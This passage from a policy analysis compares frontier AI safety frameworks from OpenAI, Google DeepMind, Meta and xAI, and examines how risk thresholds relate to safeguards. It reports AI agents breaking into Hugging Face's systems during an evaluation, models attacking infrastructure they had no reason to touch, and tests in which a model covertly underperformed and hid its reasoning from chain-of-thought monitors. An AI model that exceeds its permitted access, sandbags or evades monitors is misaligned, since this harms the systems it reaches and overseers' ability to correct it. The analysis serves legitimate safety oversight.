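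OpenAI came to agree, calling the practice of rerunning the tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" in the change log for version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 replaces this practice with a closer assessment of each safeguard. It also drops the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had no operational role in the work.

According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored its promises in version 1 to have independent third parties audit its scorecards and to test models it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In version 2, OpenAI promises outside testing only where it decides a deployment warrants it. AI Lab Watch considers this weaker than the old promise but more honest.

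### Version 2 gives harm its own column

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and there is a plausible path from it to harm on this scale. The harm must also be new (not achievable with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria, but persuasion, which version 1 had included, did not.

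Each category has two capability thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. At Critical, it opens up a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI sets these out in a table that has separate columns for the capability, the harm and the safeguards. The cybersecurity part, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Level | What the model can do | Associated harm | Safeguard guidelines |
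|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Many more attacks of existing kinds; if the model can also act autonomously for long periods, it might bypass OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
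| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for instance through attacks on military or industrial systems | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

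The harm column lets readers judge whether the safeguards would reduce a stated harm, which they could not do if the framework listed only capabilities and controls. For High biological capability, OpenAI describes the harm as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents. A reader can then ask whether a classifier, or a rule about who gets access, would make those attacks less frequent.

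Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI works through the ways in which the harm could come about in the planned deployment. It picks safeguards for each one, then a method of measuring how well each safeguard works and a level that the safeguard must reach. That level is a control requirement. The results go into a Safeguards Report with four parts:

1. the routes to severe harm, each matched to its safeguards and security controls
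2. evidence of how well those safeguards work
3. an assessment of the residual risk
4. any notable limitations of the information

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether the safeguards are enough. It also considers how capable the model is, what the threat model predicts, and how much risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose new ones.

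This text separates the layers better than most. The second and third parts of the report are separate entries, so the group could still find the remaining risk too high after a classifier passed its test. OpenAI also presents its list of possible safeguards as examples and warns against treating it as a "definitive checklist". Anthropic's version 2.2, which took effect a month later, had no comparable step for most of its thresholds.

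The security appendix is an exception. It lists practices OpenAI will require for High models, including multi-factor authentication, limited access rights, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular outside audits. Like Anthropic's staffing target, these practices only loosely indicate whether the weights are safe. AI Lab Watch thinks nobody can judge a company's security from principles like these, and would have liked OpenAI to name the attackers it expects to withstand. These security controls are the only safeguard in the table for a model with High self-improvement capability.

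### "Sufficiently minimize"

Under version 2, OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework doesn't state what level of risk is sufficient. Suppose the harm is an attack that kills 5,000 people. Safeguards that reduce its probability to 1 in 100 per year would leave an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, while safeguards that reduce it to 1 in 10,000 would leave an expected toll of 0.5. The Safety Advisory Group could call either result sufficient without contradicting the framework.

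Under the two-way test, "sufficiently minimize" is closer to an outcome threshold, but one without a number. It names no safeguard, so a developer can't satisfy it just by installing one, as it could with a rule that a classifier must block 95% of uplift. But somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for each release, and they do it by approving a set of safeguards. The approved safeguards are then the best public evidence of how much risk OpenAI accepts. The same happens on a smaller scale in the appendix on misuse, where monitors are supposed to catch users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame".

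OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. Version 2 did strengthen the process, since version 1 had nothing as good as the Safeguards Report. The new requirements cover what evidence the group should see, but leave open what that evidence has to show.

AI Lab Watch credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together, but calls the High standard "super vague". It points out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be both necessary and enough at any level of capability, so this requirement doesn't distinguish High from any other level. It concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

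AI Lab Watch is most worried about misaligned models. Under the framework, OpenAI can deal with each known route to harm by establishing any one of five claims, for example that the model cannot act alone, that it has good values, or that monitors would catch it. Some of the suggested evidence is the model's good behavior in tests or past deployments. AI Lab Watch objects that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would show up in testing.

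OpenAI never argues at length for leaving the decision to a panel, but its framework suggests several reasons for doing so. Deployments differ in who can use the model and what it can access, so a fixed list of safeguards would fit some of them badly. Many safeguard techniques still need research. OpenAI also notes that it may need significant safeguards against new kinds of harm that have never happened, and these have no accident record from which to calculate a rate. A panel can also notice things that a score leaves out, such as a badly designed evaluation, and it can take other companies' conduct into account. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

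This is a good argument against claiming false precision, but a weaker one for leaving the standard open. OpenAI's panel would presumably be no better at estimating numbers of attackers than the experts Murray and colleagues consulted. It could still write down in advance a rough ceiling, even one expressed in words, or the findings that would make it refuse a release. It would then have to judge whether a given model met that standard.

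The case also depends on who does the judging. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The group only makes recommendations, and leadership can decide without it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The framework openly lists "accepting any residual risks" among that person's duties but sets no limit on how much risk they may accept. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board may reverse them, but AI Lab Watch expects that in practice OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants.

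### The unwritten Critical standard

Version 2 has a stricter rule for Critical models, under which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The gap is also bigger, because OpenAI neither specifies those safeguards nor defines the standard. In section 4.4, OpenAI explains that it has no Critical models and writes that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

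OpenAI has a decent reason to wait, the same one that later led Anthropic to stop writing fixed lists of controls for future models. OpenAI's default is also safe on paper, because work stops if a standard is missing.

The halt is weak because it ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the rule does not state where OpenAI must specify them, how far in advance, or who has to agree that the standard is high enough. Elsewhere, the framework adds that a Critical model's safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as at release, but this again leaves "sufficiently" undefined. The halt would constrain OpenAI only if it wrote the standard before it had a model waiting to proceed.

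### July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Astra, which OpenAI was then developing, was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining workloads one by one.

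A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

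On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many of the Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and would "evolve" the framework accordingly.

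By then, outsiders were asking who at OpenAI still did this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The same post said OpenAI believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model two days later, on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning.

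OpenAI deserves some credit for the designation. The threshold requires a model to break many hardened critical systems, and the evidence that Astra could do so was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which in-house experts gave the model no ideas and supervised it only for safety and validation. After 29 hours, Astra could take over a computer through a build of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release. In a second trial, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. However, the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of the firm's test suites. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the designation by arguing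 that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems.

OpenAI had no fixed Critical safeguards to fall short of, so it probably faced less of the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic and found it easier to be frank about what Astra could do. The finding also constrained the company less, since OpenAI could decide afterwards what the finding required.

### What OpenAI accepted as enough

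Two requirements in the 1 September post come closest to a Critical standard. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. Safeguards must also be able to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI also required Astra to be well aligned, and treated monitoring as a second layer.

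These requirements rightly describe what the safeguards have to achieve without dictating the means. But "robustly", like "sufficiently", leaves the required level undefined. The only announced test for release was whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, which is the test OpenAI already used for High models.

The system card contains what OpenAI calls a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI, the full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The framework allows the company to make this judgment itself. The public summary lists outcomes that OpenAI wants to avoid, such as a self-spreading exploit against a widely deployed system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, or a break-in at international financial systems with multibillion-dollar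 consequences. It includes no estimate of how likely any of them is with the safeguards on. Version 2 of the framework calls for an assessment of residual risk in the internal report, but the public can't see its conclusion.

Most of the published evidence about misuse concerns how well individual safeguards perform. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this on the model alone, without the classifiers that also protect the public version. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which used at least 200,000 GPU-hours, found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company then added mitigations for them.

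A 91.5% refusal rate could accompany a very low risk of harm or a fairly high one, depending on the other safeguards, the number of attempts and the damage a successful attempt would do. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a probability of 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account bans would stop many people well before the twentieth. OpenAI's public summary has plenty of information on how hard the safeguards are to beat, but it lacks the numbers for attempts and damage needed for an estimate of expected harm like the one Clymer and colleagues outline.

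Access rules affect who can attack, as well as how easily. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 92% of the tasks with this access and 2.4% without it. If the vetting works, the restriction should considerably reduce the number of dangerous users. But ordinary users have the same underlying model, so the protection still depends on how hard the model is to jailbreak.

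The evidence about the model acting on its own is more mixed. In a test inspired by the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks, with a tempting piece of infrastructure nearby that they had no legitimate reason to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted it in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour.

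However, OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly always. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In another test, Astra revealed less in its reasoning just because OpenAI had told it that a monitor was reading, but a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and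 did not test whether Astra would succeed.

Version 2 of the framework requires that, if a model with High or Critical capabilities turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the company's public answer that the worrying results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less inclined than its predecessor to break safety rules. This answer addresses propensity but leaves the capability in place. It relies on alignment tests to show that the model won't use that capability, which is the kind of evidence AI Lab Watch had doubted in 2025. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a fair caveat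 that nevertheless qualifies one of the main supports for the decision.

### No revision came first

OpenAI did not revise the Preparedness Framework before it designated Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 version. The company published one related document in between, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how its practices line up with new laws. This document serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's law, but OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

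OpenAI could make a reasonable case that it did not break its own rule. It expected to make the update in section 4.4 but never promised to. The duty to halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, it had specified safeguards and described them publicly, and the rule does not require it to put them in the framework itself.

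That defence is consistent with the rule's wording, but it shows how little the rule required. OpenAI specified a set of safeguards for Astra and judged them sufficient, whereas a Critical standard would be something that Astra, or the next model, could fail. When a company chooses its safeguards and declares them sufficient in the same announcement, readers cannot tell whether it would have accepted weaker ones. OpenAI also restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra before it announced the designation, so its new security requirements, not the framework's halt, determined when that work could resume.

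OpenAI's framework is one of the few that have led a developer to slow down. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But the company chose how long to wait and the conditions for resuming training, which were control requirements in this report's terms. Those conditions may well have been sensible, though OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the risk that would remain once they were met.

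In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described a rewrite as under way in August. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December. On 18 November it issued a statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn.

### What the thresholds and monitoring missed

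Version 2 requires safeguards throughout development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not classified the model that broke into Hugging Face as Critical. For a model with High cyber capability, it requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and an evaluation run may not count as deployment at all. AI Lab Watch had also found it unclear whether this requirement applied to every such model or only to those that could act autonomously for long periods. That ambiguity later came up in a complaint about another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A model could therefore have weaker protections inside the company than the models its customers used. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

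This gap is a problem during evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI is supposed to test a variant of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools, to find out what an attacker could get from it. This is the right way to measure capability, but it also puts the model in the state in which it can do the most damage. The framework uses testing to learn about risk but provides little guidance on the risk from the tests themselves.

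Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated it on the training runs and internal deployments it considered most dangerous, and acknowledges that it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The model in the incident went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's report of an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is a general danger in frameworks built on capability thresholds, because when the developer's estimate of a model's capabilities determines which controls apply, an estimate that is too low also removes the controls most likely to reveal the mistake.

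OpenAI had anticipated part of this. The harm column for High cyber capability includes the risk that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk, but the safeguards listed beside it did not cover the place where the failure happened. The definition of severe harm would not have helped either. A break-in at one company falls far below the threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. That is a defensible way to decide where to focus, but a small containment failure is also evidence about how a larger one might happen, and a framework that covers only the largest harms can exclude it.

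Since then OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That threshold doesn't correspond to either of the levels in version 2. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, reports from the November statement that OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. An auditor could measure that stopping time, but how much harm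 it prevents depends mostly on how long it takes somebody to give the instruction, which could be an hour under the August arrangements.

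## Google DeepMind and Meta: risk before and after mitigation

OpenAI's first framework rated models with and without safeguards and based its decisions on the rating with safeguards. Google DeepMind rates a model's capabilities before counting any safeguards, then considers the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta's first framework let safeguards change a model's rating, and its second still does in part.

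Both companies' current frameworks date from April 2026. Google has published four versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024, most recently version 3.1 (2026). Meta replaced its February 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

### Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". To set a CCL, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need for each. Because the definition excludes safeguards, adding a classifier cannot move a model below a CCL.

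One of these levels, CBRN uplift level 1, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google tests for this with what it calls early warning evaluations. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, in case a later model crosses the CCL before the next full assessment.

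Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A GovAI team member welcomes this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in those two words and that Google doesn't explain the difference between them. Evaluators therefore can't complete the technical assessment of which level a model has reached without first making a value judgement about how much harm counts as severe.

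### From a level to a release

Once a model reaches CBRN uplift level 1, Google has to consider the security of its weights and the safeguards for its release.

For security, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+". This is the second of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It is more informative than OpenAI's list of security practices because it specifies the types of attacker. Google reasons that a leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be very capable of stealing it. The second point is weak, like Anthropic's argument about insiders, because a single thief could publish the weights.

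Before releasing the model outside the company, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the residual risk. The factors it may consider match the terms of the expected-harm formula quite closely. Red-teaming and refusal rates are evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. The size of the deployment and the record of attempted misuse bear on the number of attempts, and the severity of past events bears on the harm from each success. Google writes that safeguards must be stronger if the data suggest that attempts are likely, so a reviewer following its procedure would have reason to notice a rise in attempts like the one in the first section's example.

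For a model at a CCL, Google also prepares a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the severe risks are now acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" then decides. The GovAI post objects that Google doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The safety report for one of Google's recent models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), follows the same order. Google first assesses each misuse capability against its CCL, then reports separately on the safeguards, including how well they withstand jailbreaks.

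The safety case and the residual risk assessment both require a sufficiency claim. In its deployment review, Google therefore separates capability, mitigation and remaining risk about as well as OpenAI does in its Safeguards Report.

### When Google accepts the remaining risk

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, it said that it now described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The criteria are less clear. Under version 3.1, Google approves a release if safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". The glossary refers readers to the capability levels for what counts as acceptable, but those levels describe models without safeguards.

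Perhaps Google means that a model with safeguards should add no more harm than a model that never reached the level. That would be an outcome threshold if Google also said how much harm is severe. METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, which helps explain why Google gives no figure. But Google still has to decide how much risk is acceptable each time it approves a release.

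Google also uses two baselines. It measures the capability level against a world without generative AI, but when it assesses residual risk, it may consider what other public models can already do. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

Suppose there would be one attack a year without generative AI, and a competitor's poorly guarded model raises this to three. Google then releases an equally capable model with equally poor safeguards. The number might rise only to 3.1, because most attackers already have the help they need. Google's release adds 0.1 attacks a year to the current total, but the two models together cause 2.1 more than there would be without generative AI. The competitor can then argue that its own next release also adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep",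 in which one company's weak mitigations here make another company's risk look acceptable.

Google DeepMind's rule for security, which is looser than its rule for deployment, is the clearest case of conflation in its framework. The company can accept a model that lacks the recommended security level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This compares one set of controls with another without considering harm. If every developer's weights were easy to steal, Google could match their security and still leave an unacceptable risk of theft.

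Google can also set the recommendation aside if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. That is at least a judgement about risk, though it sets no upper limit on the risk Google can accept. An open release would still have to pass the deployment review, which should be difficult because people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

For the misuse levels, Google requires the deployment review only before external release, so a model with dangerous cyber capabilities could be tested internally without this review. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was in an internal evaluation. For models that reach its levels for misalignment and automated AI research, Google reviews high-risk internal uses but exempts further development from that review.

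### Meta's first framework

Meta (2025) called its method "outcomes-led". It named six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that might be enough to cause it and listed the capabilities a model would need to enable them. It then graded models by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario. Meta argued that capabilities change more than the outcomes people want to prevent, and that this method avoids treating a model as dangerous merely because it has a particular ability.

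The outcome Meta labelled CB 1 is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small cells of such people gain enough ability to complete complex chemical or biological work. Meta's grades apply to all its scenarios, and it revised them in 2026:

| Grade | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
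| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate ("or lower" since 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

In the 2025 version, the second half of the Critical definition depends on mitigations. Suppose a model would enable an unskilled cell to carry out the CB 1 scenario, and nothing else would. Meta trains it to refuse, adds a filter, and concludes that it can mitigate the risk. The model is then no longer Critical. A High model does not enable any scenario, so this one isn't High either unless Meta grades it with the safeguards on. If the safeguards look good enough, the model becomes Moderate and Meta can release it. Although it still has the dangerous knowledge,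 it gets the same grade as a model that never did.

Elsewhere in the document, Meta wrote that it would assign any model that uniquely enabled a scenario to the Critical threshold, without mentioning mitigation. Read this way, the grade describes the model before safeguards, which contradicts the table.

A model's grade could also fall without any new safeguard. If a model enabled a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If Meta found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework, and the model could move down to High. This is partly reasonable, because a group that can produce a weapon may still be unable to use it. But Meta would look for the extra barrier after seeing the test result, while development was paused. Critics raised the same timing problem when Anthropic revised its rules.

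The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that it was unclear how to interpret the word "uniquely". Meta explained in its glossary that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means a model could avoid the Critical grade because a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

### The 2026 revision

Meta published version 2 on 7 April 2026. The next day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it announced the new framework along with a safety report for its Muse Spark model.

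The new grades mostly depend on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. This standard is easier to meet than the old one, so more models should get a high grade. Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". This softens the consequences less than it appears to, because Meta could already resume work under the 2025 version once it had found adequate mitigations. Meta now requires safeguards to be "defined, implemented and validated", which is arguably stricter, but it no longer presents stopping as the default.

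Meta now says that its grades describe risk before mitigation. It typically tests a version of the model without safeguards, and its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign a grade. After adding mitigations, Meta assesses the residual risk separately, usually by asking how much the model would still contribute to each scenario. A model graded High or Critical can be deployed only if its residual risk is no greater than that of a moderate model.

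Meta's initial grade still depends partly on mitigations. One route to Critical requires that Meta "cannot" mitigate the risk, so staff must judge the safeguards to assign a grade that is supposed to ignore them. If Meta later finds a safeguard that works, the model no longer qualifies as Critical by that route. Meta also grades a model for a particular kind of deployment. For open weights, it tests what users could achieve by fine-tuning the model, but it doesn't do this for an ordinary public interface. Keeping the weights private, which is itself a kind of mitigation, can therefore lower the grade.

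### Does starting from outcomes prevent conflation?

There is a good argument for Meta's method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that outcome-based thresholds offer a way to link models to the harm they might ultimately cause. A developer who has named a harm can at least ask whether a safeguard makes it less likely, and Meta's threat scenarios make that question more specific.

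But Meta doesn't set thresholds for the outcomes it lists. It says that it wants to prevent the spread of certain weapons to unskilled people, but not what probability of this it would accept. Some of its outcomes also described what an attacker or model can do, rather than a harm. In 2025, for example, the first cyber outcome was the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Meta clearly improved this outcome in 2026 by rewording it to refer to attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

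Meta took the opposite approach to loss of control, which it added in 2026. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Both are failures of controls. Meta chose them because many routes to catastrophe pass through such failures and because the eventual harms are hard to foresee. This is a practical choice, but the answer to both questions in the two-way test is yes. A disaster could follow if people ignored a working monitor's warnings, and a monitor could fail while the system did nothing harmful. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended, instead of giving an argument that connects the control to the harm.

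The most serious problem comes at the end of the process, when Meta decides whether to deploy a model externally. For models above moderate risk in the chemical and biological domain, its acceptance criteria are based on evidence of "reliable refusal". Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. A model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of adversarial attacks.

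A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass. If an unskilled cell needed ten answers, it might get about six before rephrasing any questions. Whether those six would significantly help the cell depends on which ones they were, what its members already knew, and whether Meta's monitoring caught them. Meta doesn't explain in its framework how a score of 80% or 40% reduces the risk of CB 1 to a moderate level. It calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them for more dangerous models, and requires the separate assessment of residual risk. But these figures, which measure a safeguard's performance, are Meta's most concrete statement of what it will accept.

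Meta's criteria for loss of control are similar. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment, where the score is presumably the share of cases in which the model misbehaves. Meta again describes these criteria as examples that will inform a broader judgement.

Starting from outcomes helped Meta decide what to test, but Meta still conflated outcome thresholds with mitigations when it had to say what was good enough. Google starts from capabilities, though it defines most of them by the harm they would add, and its deployment review avoids reducing acceptable risk to a safeguard's score. A framework can start from outcomes or capabilities and still conflate thresholds with mitigations, depending on what the company ultimately compares with its release standard.

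### What each rating shows and hides

Three invented models illustrate the difference between rating risk before and after mitigation. As in the first section, every attack does the same harm.

| Model | Added attacks per year without safeguards | Uplift blocked | Added attacks per year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 95% | 0.09 |
| B | 1.8 | 50% | 0.9 |
| C | 0.09 | 0% | 0.09 |

A rating before mitigation would put A and B in the same category. People would learn that both models are hazardous, but not that B, as released, adds ten times as many attacks as A. A company that published only this rating would get no credit for better safeguards, and customers could not tell which product was safer.

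A and C get the same rating after mitigation, because each adds 0.09 attacks a year. This comparison is the one that matters for release if the safeguards work as expected, but it doesn't show how much A depends on them. If someone finds a jailbreak that defeats A's classifier completely, A's figure rises twentyfold while C's stays the same. The developer has to estimate the 95% reduction before the public has had a chance to attack the classifier. Under Meta's 2025 definition, the grade could depend on an even less certain judgement, that the company would be *able* to mitigate the risk.

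The two ratings also suit different decisions. A thief who copies A's weights can remove the safeguards, so the security of those weights should depend on the 1.8. In 2025, Meta based security on a grade that safeguards could lower. It would have restricted a model graded Critical or High to a small group of staff, but if refusal training lowered the grade to Moderate, security depended on the release strategy. Training the model to refuse could have led Meta to guard the weights less closely. Google avoids this by attaching its recommended security level to the CCL. Meta now also bases security on the grade before mitigation, except where the old "cannot be mitigated" clause still decides whether a model is High or Critical.

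## xAI's framework: a refusal rate as the test of acceptable risk

Meta offers its refusal scores as examples and assesses residual risk separately. xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, went further and made a refusal score its criterion for acceptable risk. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) gave two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model:

- For malicious use, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI measures this on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
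- For loss of control, the model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, the honesty test that Meta also uses.

xAI (2025) kept both figures when it revised the framework in December. xAI (2026) dropped both from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, which appears to be the current one. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and has since started calling itself SpaceXSI, but its frameworks all carry the old name.

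### Where the harm went

xAI did describe the harm it had in mind. In August 2025 it focused on requests with a foreseeable, more than trivial chance of causing a catastrophe, which it defined as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it switched to the definition in California's new law, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But xAI used the definition to pick out the requests that needed stronger safeguards. It didn't plan to compare the risk left after those safeguards with any limit. For that decision it had the answer rate.

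An answer rate measures how well refusal training and filters work, so a ceiling on it is a control requirement. The ceiling fails the two-way test in both directions. A capable model that answers 4% of restricted queries could do great harm if many people are asking, while a weak model that answers 10% might do almost none. xAI called its figure of 1 in 20 a criterion for accepting risk but gave no argument linking it to a level of harm. None of the other developers' frameworks discussed so far conflates outcome thresholds with mitigations as plainly.

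xAI reasoned differently about nuclear and radiological weapons. It judged that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk" there, because they had probably not trained on secret nuclear information and because strict controls on nuclear material would stop people from acting on an answer. That is a short sufficiency claim, and a critic can dispute it. The blog AI Lab Watch did so in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), objecting that the same reasoning would clear every future model too.

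### Asking again

Someone who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt independently has a probability r of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

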